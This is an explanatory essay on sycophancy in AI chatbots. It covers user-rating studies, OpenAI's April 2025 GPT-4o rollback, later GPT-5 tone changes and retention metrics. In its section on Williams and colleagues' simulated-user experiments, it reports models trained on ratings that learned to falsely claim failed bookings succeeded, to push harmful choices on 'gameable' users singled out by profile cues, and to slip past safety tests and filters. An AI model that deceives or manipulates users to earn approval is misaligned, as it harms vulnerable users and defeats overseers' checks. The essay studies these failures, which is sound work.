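*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains why even a careful reasoner can fail to discount a chatbot's agreement the way people discount a salesman's flattery. The paper treats sycophancy as a problem of sampling. A sycophantic chatbot can offer only true examples, selected to fit what the user already thinks.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a woman thinks her flatmate is equally likely to be selfish or merely busy, and that small acts of neglect are twice as likely from a selfish flatmate as from a busy one. If she came across such acts by chance, each would double the odds of selfishness, and three would take them from even to 8 to 1, or about 89 per cent. But a chatbot that picks out only acts of neglect would find three whichever explanation was true, so its list should not change her estimate. If she mistakes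 the list for a fair sample, she can reason correctly from it and still end up nearly certain without having learned anything. In the paper's experiment, people tried to discover a hidden rule, and a chatbot's default behaviour raised their confidence without bringing them closer to the truth.

The conversation feels useful to the woman. She began unsure and finished with a clear view and supporting evidence, so she has good reason to click thumbs-up.

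Flattery can also put people off. University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes a study in which some participants talked to a chatbot that both changed its opinion to match theirs and complimented them. They grew sceptical and found the conversation less genuine. When the chatbot moved towards the user's opinion without paying compliments, people noticed the shift much less and often thought the chatbot more authentic. This counts against the idea that users will reward any flattery, and fits the finding in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* that people do not warm to obsequiousness. But if users rate obvious flattery lower and quiet agreement higher, training on their ratings will favour the kind of sycophancy that they and the developer's testers are least likely to spot.

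Many users also say they want chatbots to challenge and correct them more, according to a survey cited in Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree*. The survey also found that conversations with AI were nearly three times less likely than social platforms to make people doubt their beliefs. *Designed to Agree* argues that the trouble may lie more in how developers design chatbots than in what users want. But users may sincerely want to be challenged without this affecting their ratings, because they answer a survey about chatbots in general and rate a particular reply about their own conduct.

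A similar gap appears in research on empathy. *The AI Empathy Paradox* reports four studies, led by Joshua Wenger, in which people chose between an empathetic reply from a human and one from ChatGPT. Before seeing the replies, 57 to 62 per cent chose the human. After reading them, people rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and more validating. Those ratings may be accurate, but asking people what sort of help they want still gives developers a different answer from asking how they liked the help they got, and thumb and heart buttons record only how they liked it.

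### What a model learns from simulated users

The experiments so far concern people's reactions to existing models. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a model trains on such reactions. Experimenting on real users would have been costly and ethically doubtful, so they had other models play the users. The training went in rounds:

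1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about 128,000 opening situations. In some, a user confided in a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use. In others, a user wanted to book a ticket, wondered whether to try something harmful for the first time, or asked about politics.
2. The model in training, a small safety-trained Llama with 8 billion parameters, answered.
3. A second model, playing the user, rated the answer as that user might.
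4. The training method took the best- and worst-rated conversations as examples and made answers like the first more likely and answers like the second less likely. The updated model then went back to step 2.

At first, the researchers had every simulated user reward pleasing answers, even harmful ones. The Llama model's initial advice was almost entirely acceptable, except for some replies to users considering something harmful. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged users in the therapy conversations to give in to their temptations. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip.

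Many real users would resent a therapist who encouraged their drug habit, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Most rated answers sensibly, while a minority, whom the paper calls "gameable", rewarded answers that encouraged harmful behaviour. Background notes about each user included clues to which kind they were, such as a description of them as gullible or independent-minded. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else proper advice.

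A small minority of gameable users is enough for training to push a model towards treating them differently. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are gameable. A model that encourages everyone displeases the other 980, and a model that encourages no one displeases the 20. A model that can tell the two groups apart pleases all 1,000, so training favours it. The notes do not have to mention gullibility, because the model can use any detail that separates the groups.

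This also makes the behaviour hard to catch. With 2 per cent of users gameable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Two attempted remedies had unexpected results:

- The researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training. Even when these made up as much as three-quarters of the data, the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations fell only slightly, but the model did better on the safety tests.
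- They had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. This often helped. In the booking conversations it stopped the lies, but the model learned to steer people away from booking instead, which the filter was worse at recognising.

The experiment shows what happens when a chatbot is trained on exploitable ratings, but not how many real users give such ratings. When Meta trained on real users' hearts, the main trick Han and colleagues found was that the model said goodbye too often, which is far milder. Meta also weighted its reward mostly toward helpfulness and safety, whereas Williams and colleagues used user ratings alone. However, averages like Meta's would barely change if the model behaved differently with only one user in fifty. The Llama model's small size does not seem to explain the experiment's result, since Williams and colleagues saw similar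 behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Later work suggests that a model can adapt its agreement to the user without any such training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to elicit unwarranted agreement. Putting a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of such agreement by about 7 percentage points. Chatbots with memory features have this kind of information about their users, so a reward based on those users' ratings would act on an existing tendency.

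The same paper gives a reason to doubt that replacing users with a model as judge would solve the problem. The researchers wrote scoring rules around values they thought likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small Llama model on the judge's scores. After 1,000 training steps, rules that emphasised these values produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than matching rules that played them down. The effect was modest, but it arose without any user feedback.

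### From one conversation to several weeks

Most of these studies measure liking within minutes. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of 981 people by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

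People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The trial cannot establish that heavy use caused this, because participants chose how long to spend beyond a small daily minimum instead of being randomly assigned an amount. Lonely people may turn to a chatbot more, and something else, such as a break-up halfway through the month, could increase both loneliness and chatting. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start helps with the first possibility but not the second. The trial also did not compare flattering chatbots with candid ones, so it provides little direct evidence about sycophancy.

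In this trial, the heaviest users were, on average, the people doing worst. A developer that measures success by messages or daily visits would count them as its greatest successes, whether or not their heavy use was the cause.

Enthusiasm can be equally misleading. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a flood of emails in March 2025 from people having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. The reporters describe these emails as one of the first signs that the chatbot was destabilising some users. Public complaints about GPT-4o's flattery followed within weeks.

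### Would a later rating be better?

One remedy is to have users rate advice after they have lived with the results, when flattery that led to trouble should score badly. This works where the results are plain, as with code that fails or a ticket that was never booked.

How much the delay helps depends on how far the later rating reflects those results. Say that a flattering answer leads a candid one by b on immediate liking, and that the candid answer leads by c on actual consequences. If a share s of the later rating reflects consequences and the rest is remembered liking, the candid answer wins only when

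s × c > (1 − s) × b, which means s > b / (b + c)

With b at 0.2 and c at 0.3, consequences have to make up more than 40 per cent of the later rating. They would make up nearly all of it for a failed booking but may count for much less when the advice is about a quarrel, and waiting longer does not necessarily help.

Users reward flattering advice partly because it can change the standard by which they later judge it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who were told they were right became more convinced of it and less inclined to apologise. If someone gets this advice after a quarrel with a friend and the friendship then cools, they can blame the friend, and may remember the chatbot as the only adviser who understood. They also never see what would have happened if they had apologised.

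Users can also reward harmful advice when the harm appears only after they have rated it. In one simulation by Williams and colleagues, users rated the chatbot after acting on its advice. They were deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it had a pleasant simulated experience. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks and nudge users towards trying it. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic because it assumes that the harmful choice always turns out well in the short run. But it illustrates a limit of delaying ratings, since a rating collected a week after someone's first cigarette would still come decades before the diseases that smoking can cause.

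Later ratings are also harder to collect. Fewer people will answer a question about a conversation they had last month, and those who do will probably be the ones still using the chatbot, so their ratings will make it look better than it is. As with return visits, it is hard to tell which answer led to a good or bad rating.

A developer could avoid some of these problems by giving two versions of a model to two randomly assigned groups of users and asking them weeks later about their lives instead of the chatbot, such as whether they settled a quarrel or are still speaking to the other person. Users would then not have to trace an outcome to a particular answer. The results could guide decisions about what to release, but they could not easily replace thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the training reward, which needs a score for each answer. The method would also still rely on the user's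 account, even though part of the harm in a quarrel falls on the other person, who gets no apology and is never asked for a rating.

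## The April 2025 GPT-4o update

In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers thought a new version of GPT-4o seemed wrong, but users in an A/B test liked it. OpenAI released the version and withdrew it within days. The company then published a post-mortem, and dozens of employees later talked to reporters, so outsiders know more about this decision than about any similar one.

### How HH won

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times. They report that engineers working on the update created many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe, hoping to improve its science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. The engineers chose the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and tried them with some ChatGPT users.

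According to four employees, users preferred the answers from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, OpenAI cared a good deal about return visits. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that the company had hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how many people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. OpenAI later bought the firm. Turley recalls that the tracking was controversial at first because researchers didn't see why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT.

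HH also had to pass a check by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the reporters that HH felt off because it did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees say that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. But the team had only an impression as evidence, because OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, and the results of the other tests looked good.

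Some experts disliked the model, but its scores were good and users were happy with it. OpenAI chose to launch it, citing "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". The release began on 24 April and reached everyone on 25 April.

### Complaints and rollback

Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users started complaining almost at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also fuelled people's anger, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse.

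By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. By Tuesday afternoon, according to Fortune, Altman had posted that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow.

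The restored version, GG, dated from late March and again became the default model for ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described GG as having "more balanced behavior". But Altman had just written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

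GPT-4o's sycophancy therefore began before HH. OpenAI's leaders received strange, enthusiastic emails in March, weeks before HH's release, which also suggests an earlier start. Changes introduced in the April update therefore cannot fully explain the sycophancy.

### Three accounts of the cause

OpenAI, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal all blame user signals, but they describe those signals differently.

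| Account | User signals involved |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, newly added to the reward |
| Hill and Valentino-DeVries | Exchanges that users liked, weighted too heavily in training; daily return visits in the A/B test |
| Schechner and colleagues | User signals including one-click feedback, after an internal shift towards relying on them |

OpenAI's post-mortem of 2 May 2025 gives the most technical detail. HH combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory of earlier conversations and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. It says memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but it has no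 evidence that this happens broadly.

Simple arithmetic shows how harmless-looking changes can do this. In the earlier business plan example, the candid answer scored 0.80 on the main reward and 0.55 on user liking, while the flattering one scored 0.70 and 0.75. Suppose the main reward has a weight of 1, and two engineers each propose a new signal that tracks user liking, with a weight of 0.3. With either signal alone, the candid answer scores higher, 0.965 to 0.925. With both, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.15 to 1.13. Each engineer could truthfully report that their change had passed its tests, and only a test of the combined model that measured flattery would reveal the problem.

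Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects slightly different explanations that other OpenAI staff gave at the time. Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. If he is right, some of the flattery came from instructions rather than training, which would help explain why changing the system prompt on Sunday night quickly reduced it. The system message can't have been the whole cause, or OpenAI wouldn't have needed to replace the model.

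The accounts conflict most clearly over what warning OpenAI received. The company says that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees remember a channel devoted to sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI means only that sycophancy was not on the testers' formal checklist. But someone who read only the post-mortem would think the company had received a vaguer warning than its employees describe.

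They also differ on how new the use of ratings was. The post-mortem says the thumbs reward was added in this update. But in its statement a few days earlier, OpenAI had described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models, and the Journal blames an internal shift towards relying on user feedback, without tying it to the April update. These accounts could all be true. Before April, OpenAI might have used thumbs to select training examples, as Meta did for its characters, and side-by-side choices in some other part of training, and then made thumbs a separate reward in the April update. If so, the update increased the influence that user ratings already had on the model, which would also explain why GG was sycophantic. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

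The most important missing fact is how heavily OpenAI weighted the thumbs reward and, before April, other user signals. It has not published exactly what the main reward measured either. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether a small amount of user feedback caused the problem or OpenAI had used a lot of it. Other developers would draw different lessons in the two cases. Meta's experiment with hearts is more useful here because the researchers stated the weights. OpenAI has also not said how large HH's lead in return visits was or how long the A/B test ran.

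### Commercial pressure or a missing test

OpenAI puts most of the blame on its testing. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety there, welcomed the company's plain admission that it had run no sycophancy tests before release, and hoped it would now test for every goal in its Model Spec. Fortune noted during the rollback that the Spec already included a rule against flattering people. Testing for sycophancy was already feasible, since Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

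A test would probably have changed the argument inside the company, because Model Behavior could have responded with a number of its own. OpenAI had just worked with MIT on the four-week trial in which the heaviest users of ChatGPT were doing worst, but it says its work on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. It also says that personal advice had not been a primary focus, because people had used ChatGPT for it much less a year before. But Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She had tested the company's models on questions about eating disorders and suicide years earlier, when the companion app Replika was using them.

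A missing test doesn't rule out a commercial explanation, though, because companies tend to measure what they care about. OpenAI had spent two years and bought a firm to learn how often people came back, but over the same period it built no release test for flattery, which its own published rules forbade. Part of the reason may be that flattery is harder to define and measure than return visits, although Anthropic's earlier test for it weakens that excuse.

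Nobody has reported that anyone at OpenAI argued for releasing HH because it would bring in money. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the New York Times that the company takes return visits as a sign that people find the chatbot useful. Someone who sincerely believed this would have released HH because its results looked like evidence of a better product, but someone who wanted only growth would have released it on the same results. The motive therefore can't be inferred from the April release, and perhaps even the people involved couldn't tell which it was.

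The rollback is hard to explain on purely commercial grounds, since OpenAI withdrew a model that had done better on return visits within three days of releasing it. But public ridicule also hurts business, and the replacement, GG, was not very candid either. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not be typical. The company has not said whether ChatGPT use fell that weekend, so the episode doesn't establish that flattery drives customers away.

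The complaints don't show that the A/B test was wrong, either. An average can rise while a minority of users comes to hate the product. Compliments may please someone at first but irritate them within days, and people in a small trial don't see a stream of other users' screenshots mocking the same behaviour.

Both causes probably contributed. The missing test explains why the warning did not stop the release of the update, and commercial priorities probably help explain why only the case for releasing it was backed by data.

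Some critics thought that a new test would not be enough. Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because people don't understand all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, argued that rewards should not come from users at all. A model rewarded for users' reactions will find ways to exploit the users themselves, which is more serious than getting some sums wrong on a mathematics test. A sycophancy test also catches only sycophancy, while a reward based on approval can favour traits that nobody has thought to test for, such as the premature goodbyes in Meta's experiment. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) thought that targeted fixes might bring small improvements but that a full solution would require deeper changes to how developers train models.

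### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its two statements OpenAI made a number of commitments:

- To treat problems of personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good.
- To add sycophancy tests to the release process, and improve its other evaluations and A/B tests.
- To give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.
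- To announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.
- To revise its use of feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".
- To give users more control, including a choice of default personalities.

The clearest evidence that OpenAI followed through came with the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on how it tested the model for safety, states that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040, where a lower score means less sycophancy. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers from the main model were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying ones.

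Those are large improvements, but OpenAI gives no starting rate for real traffic, so readers can't tell how common flattery was before or after. The company also doesn't say whether the same grader scored both the training and the tests. If it did, GPT-5 may have become especially good at avoiding the kinds of flattery that this grader detects.

With a sycophancy score, a developer can keep using user ratings and correct for the flattery they reward. In the example above, the flattering answer led by 0.02 with both new signals in place, so a sycophancy penalty of 0.03 would have put the candid answer ahead again. The correction works only when the grader detects the flattery.

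OpenAI then widened its tests to related harms. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, introduced a test set for emotional reliance, meaning answers that encourage an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The company made this and a mental-health test part of its standard review before release, which partly fulfils its promise to treat behaviour like other safety risks.

It is less clear how firmly the tests restrain a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that both new models did slightly worse than their predecessors on the emotional-reliance test. OpenAI released them while it investigated. On real traffic, the Thinking model did better than its predecessor, while Instant may have done worse. Scores for ChatGPT's default models went up and down the following year. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) shows that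 96.3 per cent of that model's answers met the company's rules on emotional reliance in deliberately difficult simulated conversations, down from 99.5 per cent for the model it replaced. OpenAI did not find the difference statistically significant.

A more troubling result came in August 2026, when OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default models again. In the same kind of simulated conversation, now about self-harm, the share of answers that broke the rules rose from 3.3 to 9.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol, the version for paying users. The increase was statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, says the company saw no increase in bad answers during tests on real users and would keep monitoring after the launch.

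This somewhat resembles April 2025, when a release also came with a reassuring live test despite a bad sign from elsewhere. The newer live test was better because it counted harmful answers instead of satisfied users. But OpenAI had cautioned in the GPT-5.1 document that such counts have wide margins of error, because harmful answers are very rare and the A/B tests are fairly small. Sol still did better on self-harm than the version of GPT-5.5 Instant that OpenAI had released in May, which broke the rules in 14.8 per cent of answers.

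None of these later documents on the default models, from GPT-5.1 to the August update, gives a score for sycophancy itself. OpenAI may well still run the test internally, but the public has no later figures to compare with GPT-5's. Measures of emotional reliance are a poor substitute, because a chatbot can endorse a terrible business plan without users becoming attached to the chatbot.

Outsiders also can't easily check whether OpenAI has ever held back a model because of its personality, since a model that never launches doesn't get a system card. In another area, OpenAI has accepted the principle of holding a model back over its behavior. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that could block the model's wider use even by OpenAI's own staff. The company introduced them, along with stricter security, because Astra is so capable at finding and exploiting software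 flaws, a very different concern from flattery.

Some of OpenAI's simpler promises are easier to confirm. The company now publishes safety results for fairly modest updates to ChatGPT, including results in which the new model scores worse than the old one. By late November 2025 users could also choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", which let them avoid some flattery or ask for more of it.

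The promise about long-term satisfaction is the vaguest and matters most for the use of ratings. OpenAI has not explained how it measures such satisfaction. If it relies on return visits, the measure might not have stopped the release of HH, which did well on them.

OpenAI never announced that it would stop using feedback from users. In the post-mortem, it called such feedback "critical to our decisions" and took responsibility for having misread it. GPT-5 launched with a router, which chooses the model for each request. OpenAI says it trains the router continuously on signals that include which responses people prefer and when they switch models. By December 2025, when Altman asked his staff to make better use of user signals, he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on them, according to Schechner and colleagues.

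## Growth targets, leaderboards and the cost of a less agreeable model

The third premise of the commercial explanation is that a developer loses users or revenue when its chatbot becomes less agreeable. OpenAI came close to testing this in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with a model it had deliberately made less flattering. However, the company changed several other things on the same day, which makes the effect of reduced flattery hard to isolate.

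### GPT-5 and the protests

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) described the new model as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 not to agree too readily, using examples that would normally lead a model to do so. The company acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can sometimes reduce user satisfaction. It said that GPT-5 had improved in other ways and that users would still have good conversations, but it gave no satisfaction figures, so readers can't tell how large any drop was or whether better coding and fewer factual errors made up for it.

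According to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, GPT-5's launch set off the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. Tangermann writes in *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash* that people used to GPT-4o's praise found GPT-5 cold and its answers short. Just over 24 hours after announcing that GPT-5 would replace all the older models, Altman said that GPT-4o would return, and paying subscribers could then choose it again.

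Users were upset about more than GPT-5's tone. OpenAI had withdrawn the older models without warning, so people lost a familiar tool, and sometimes what felt like a companion, just as the default model became less warm. Within about a week, the company also raised paying users' limits on its slower reasoning models, which suggests that some of the anger had nothing to do with flattery. Altman told Platformer and other reporters that OpenAI had "screwed some things up in the rollout" and that only a very small percentage of users had intense relationships with a model. The protest might have been much smaller if OpenAI had launched the same GPT-5 but kept GPT-4o available.

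Altman also said that revenue from the API, the service through which other companies build on OpenAI's models, had roughly doubled in the 48 hours after the launch. This is evidence that GPT-5 sold well to software developers, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT subscribers who missed GPT-4o cancelled.

OpenAI soon made GPT-5 warmer. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the model would use phrases such as "good question" and "great start" more often, and that internal tests found no increase in flattery. OpenAI may well be right about that by the definition of Li and colleagues, under which a friendly opening is sycophantic only if it makes the answer a worse guide to the truth. But OpenAI added the compliments because users had complained about the model's manner, not because they were asking better questions, and somebody with a weak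 first draft might take "great start" as a judgement of it.

### Code Orange and code red

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all OpenAI employees. He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI had already used the label "code orange" that spring for a different purpose, its effort to reduce sycophancy.

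Turley's message is the strongest evidence for the third premise. Turley, the head of ChatGPT, privately told colleagues that a safer model was not appealing to users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack who described the message to the reporters. But he may have been wrong about the cause, and their report gives no figures for how use had changed since GPT-5's release.

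The 5 per cent target suggests that growth had slowed. ChatGPT had gone from about 500 million weekly users in April to 800 million by the autumn, or roughly 7 to 8 per cent a month, while the memo's target was 5 per cent over two or three months. (The comparison is rough, since daily and weekly users are different measures and the target may have been on top of the growth OpenAI already expected.) Growth could have slowed because GPT-5 was less pleasant to talk to, because Google's chatbot had improved, or because most of the people inclined to try ChatGPT had already done so.

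Altman had announced in mid-October that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could therefore be friendlier again.

In early December Altman declared a "code red", the most urgent of OpenAI's three alert levels (yellow, orange and red), according to Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality*. Google had released Gemini 3 two weeks earlier to wide praise. In a memo described by Schechner and colleagues, Altman told staff to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks and work on ChatGPT. He asked in particular for "better use of user signals". The phrase could mean giving the signals more weight or getting more accurate information from them, and the Journal interprets it as a call to rely on them more.

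Other executives made the code red sound routine. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, called it "a way of forcing company focus" in Nolan's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to…* (2025). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had declared code reds before. User signals were evidently one part of a wider effort, since Turley listed reliability, performance, personalisation and "the way that talking to the model feels" among its aims when he looked back on it in an interview for BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026).

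Google challenged OpenAI with a more capable model, and nobody has suggested that Gemini 3 was winning users by flattering them. Fox Business reports that in the same memo, Altman promised that a new reasoning model that outperformed Gemini would come out the following week. So OpenAI was competing on both ability and appeal. Anything known to raise daily use becomes more attractive to a company in that position, even if its rival gained users for some other reason.

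ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by March 2026, according to BG2Pod. But it had missed a target of one billion by the end of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), and too many subscribers were still leaving. ChatGPT became warmer over these months, but that was not enough to meet OpenAI's goals, though its audience might have grown even more slowly without the added warmth.

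### What became of GPT-4o's manner

OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT because some subscribers wanted more time to move their creative work to GPT-5 and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". By January 2026 only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, and OpenAI removed it for good on 13 February.

That share is small but hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) took it to mean about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, it would be 800,000. Only subscribers could select GPT-4o, so the share of people who had the choice would be higher. If, for illustration, one user in twenty paid for ChatGPT, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of subscribers.

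The figure also doesn't show how many people wanted a warm chatbot, because OpenAI had changed the alternatives by then. The company says that feedback from GPT-4o's admirers "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which also let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm. Someone content with a friendly GPT-5.2 had little reason to go back, so those who stayed with GPT-4o were presumably the people these changes hadn't satisfied. Fortune quotes posts from users who said much the same, including one who wrote that other models could say "I love you" but that "only GPT‑4o made me feel it". They blamed safeguards that discouraged such relationships. OpenAI retired the model anyway, so it was willing to lose the goodwill of its most attached users once they were few enough.

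Complaints had moved ChatGPT's tone towards candour in April 2025 and towards warmth from August. The table lists the main changes to its default model after that, drawn from the GPT-5 announcement, The Decoder, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

| Date | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 is less agreeable than GPT-4o | To reduce sycophancy |
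| August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes warmer | Users found it too formal |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 gets better at recognising distress | Advice from mental-health experts |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 is warmer | Users want AI to be "enjoyable to talk to" |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 becomes more conversational | Smoother, more natural exchanges |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 becomes more "measured and grounded" | Better style and quality |
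| Early March 2026 | GPT-5.3 gives fewer caveats and dead ends | User feedback |
| Mid-March 2026 | GPT-5.3 uses fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" | Better tone in follow-ups |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions | Answers that fit the size of the task |

OpenAI removed the teasers that its chatbot put at the end of answers, which counts against the idea that the company simply maximises engagement. Teasers invite another message, so a company that wanted as many messages as possible would have kept them. Perhaps users complained about them, in which case their opinions would have favoured removing teasers even though their behaviour favoured keeping them.

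User preferences have changed how long a model thinks as well as its tone. In January 2026, according to the release notes, OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem at its standard setting because users preferred faster responses. OpenAI says it uses continuing experiments to balance speed against the quality of answers. Users notice a delay immediately but may never notice a mistake that a few more seconds of thinking would have prevented. The same weakness in user signals allows flattery to go undetected.

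None of these announcements gives the weight of user signals in the training reward. When OpenAI says that GPT-5.3 "directly reflects user feedback", it may mean that ratings entered the reward, or that staff read complaints and trained the model to avoid particular habits. OpenAI made the January change to GPT-5.2's personality by rewriting the system prompt, which requires no training.

### Does a return visit show that ChatGPT was useful?

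OpenAI defends its usage targets by arguing that people come back to a product that helps them. When the interviewer on BG2Pod asked Turley to divide 100 points among the measures he cares about, he said he would put them all on long-term retention. If enough people return after three months, he argued, "you're really solving their problems", and revenue follows. OpenAI has also said that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked.

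This argument has some merit, because a compliment may earn a thumbs-up in seconds, but somebody who keeps using ChatGPT for three months has had many chances to find out that its advice is poor or to try a rival. Turley also attributes about a third of ChatGPT's past growth to better models, another third to removing obstacles such as the need to log in, and the rest to features such as search and personalisation. If he is roughly right, a flattering manner can explain only part of the growth. The interviewer's figures also showed people returning weeks or months after they had stopped using ChatGPT, which Turley thinks happened because they discovered new uses for it. Flattery is an unlikely reason for their return, since they had not been using ChatGPT in the meantime.

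A person who returns for help with a tax form and a person who returns because ChatGPT always takes their side count equally as successes in a retention figure. Turley credits personalisation with bringing people back, and Axios reports that the default model of May 2026 draws on past chats, uploaded files and, if the user connects it, Gmail. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models gave more unwarranted agreement when they had a profile of the user. Personalisation could therefore raise retention by making answers more relevant and by making them more agreeable, and the retention figure would not distinguish the two.

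A developer can separate them only by using another judge of the answers. OpenAI says it uses experts as well as feedback. By August 2025, more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries had helped it write scoring guides for long conversations, and the company was recruiting advisers on mental health, youth development and how people interact with computers. It also said it was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". Such experts are a check on how ChatGPT treats someone in distress, but they help less in the ordinary case where it tells a user that a mediocre business plan is promising.

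### A satisfaction rating outside the company

Even if a developer ignores its own users' ratings, the public can still rate its models on LMArena, a site that launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Anyone can type a request, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one or declare a tie. By May 2025 the site had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models, according to LMArena (2025).

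A simple count of wins would favour models that had met weak opponents. LMArena therefore fits a score R to each model, using the formula that developers use to fit reward models, on a different scale:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of votes that don't end in a tie, and a model with an 11-point lead should win about 51.6 per cent.

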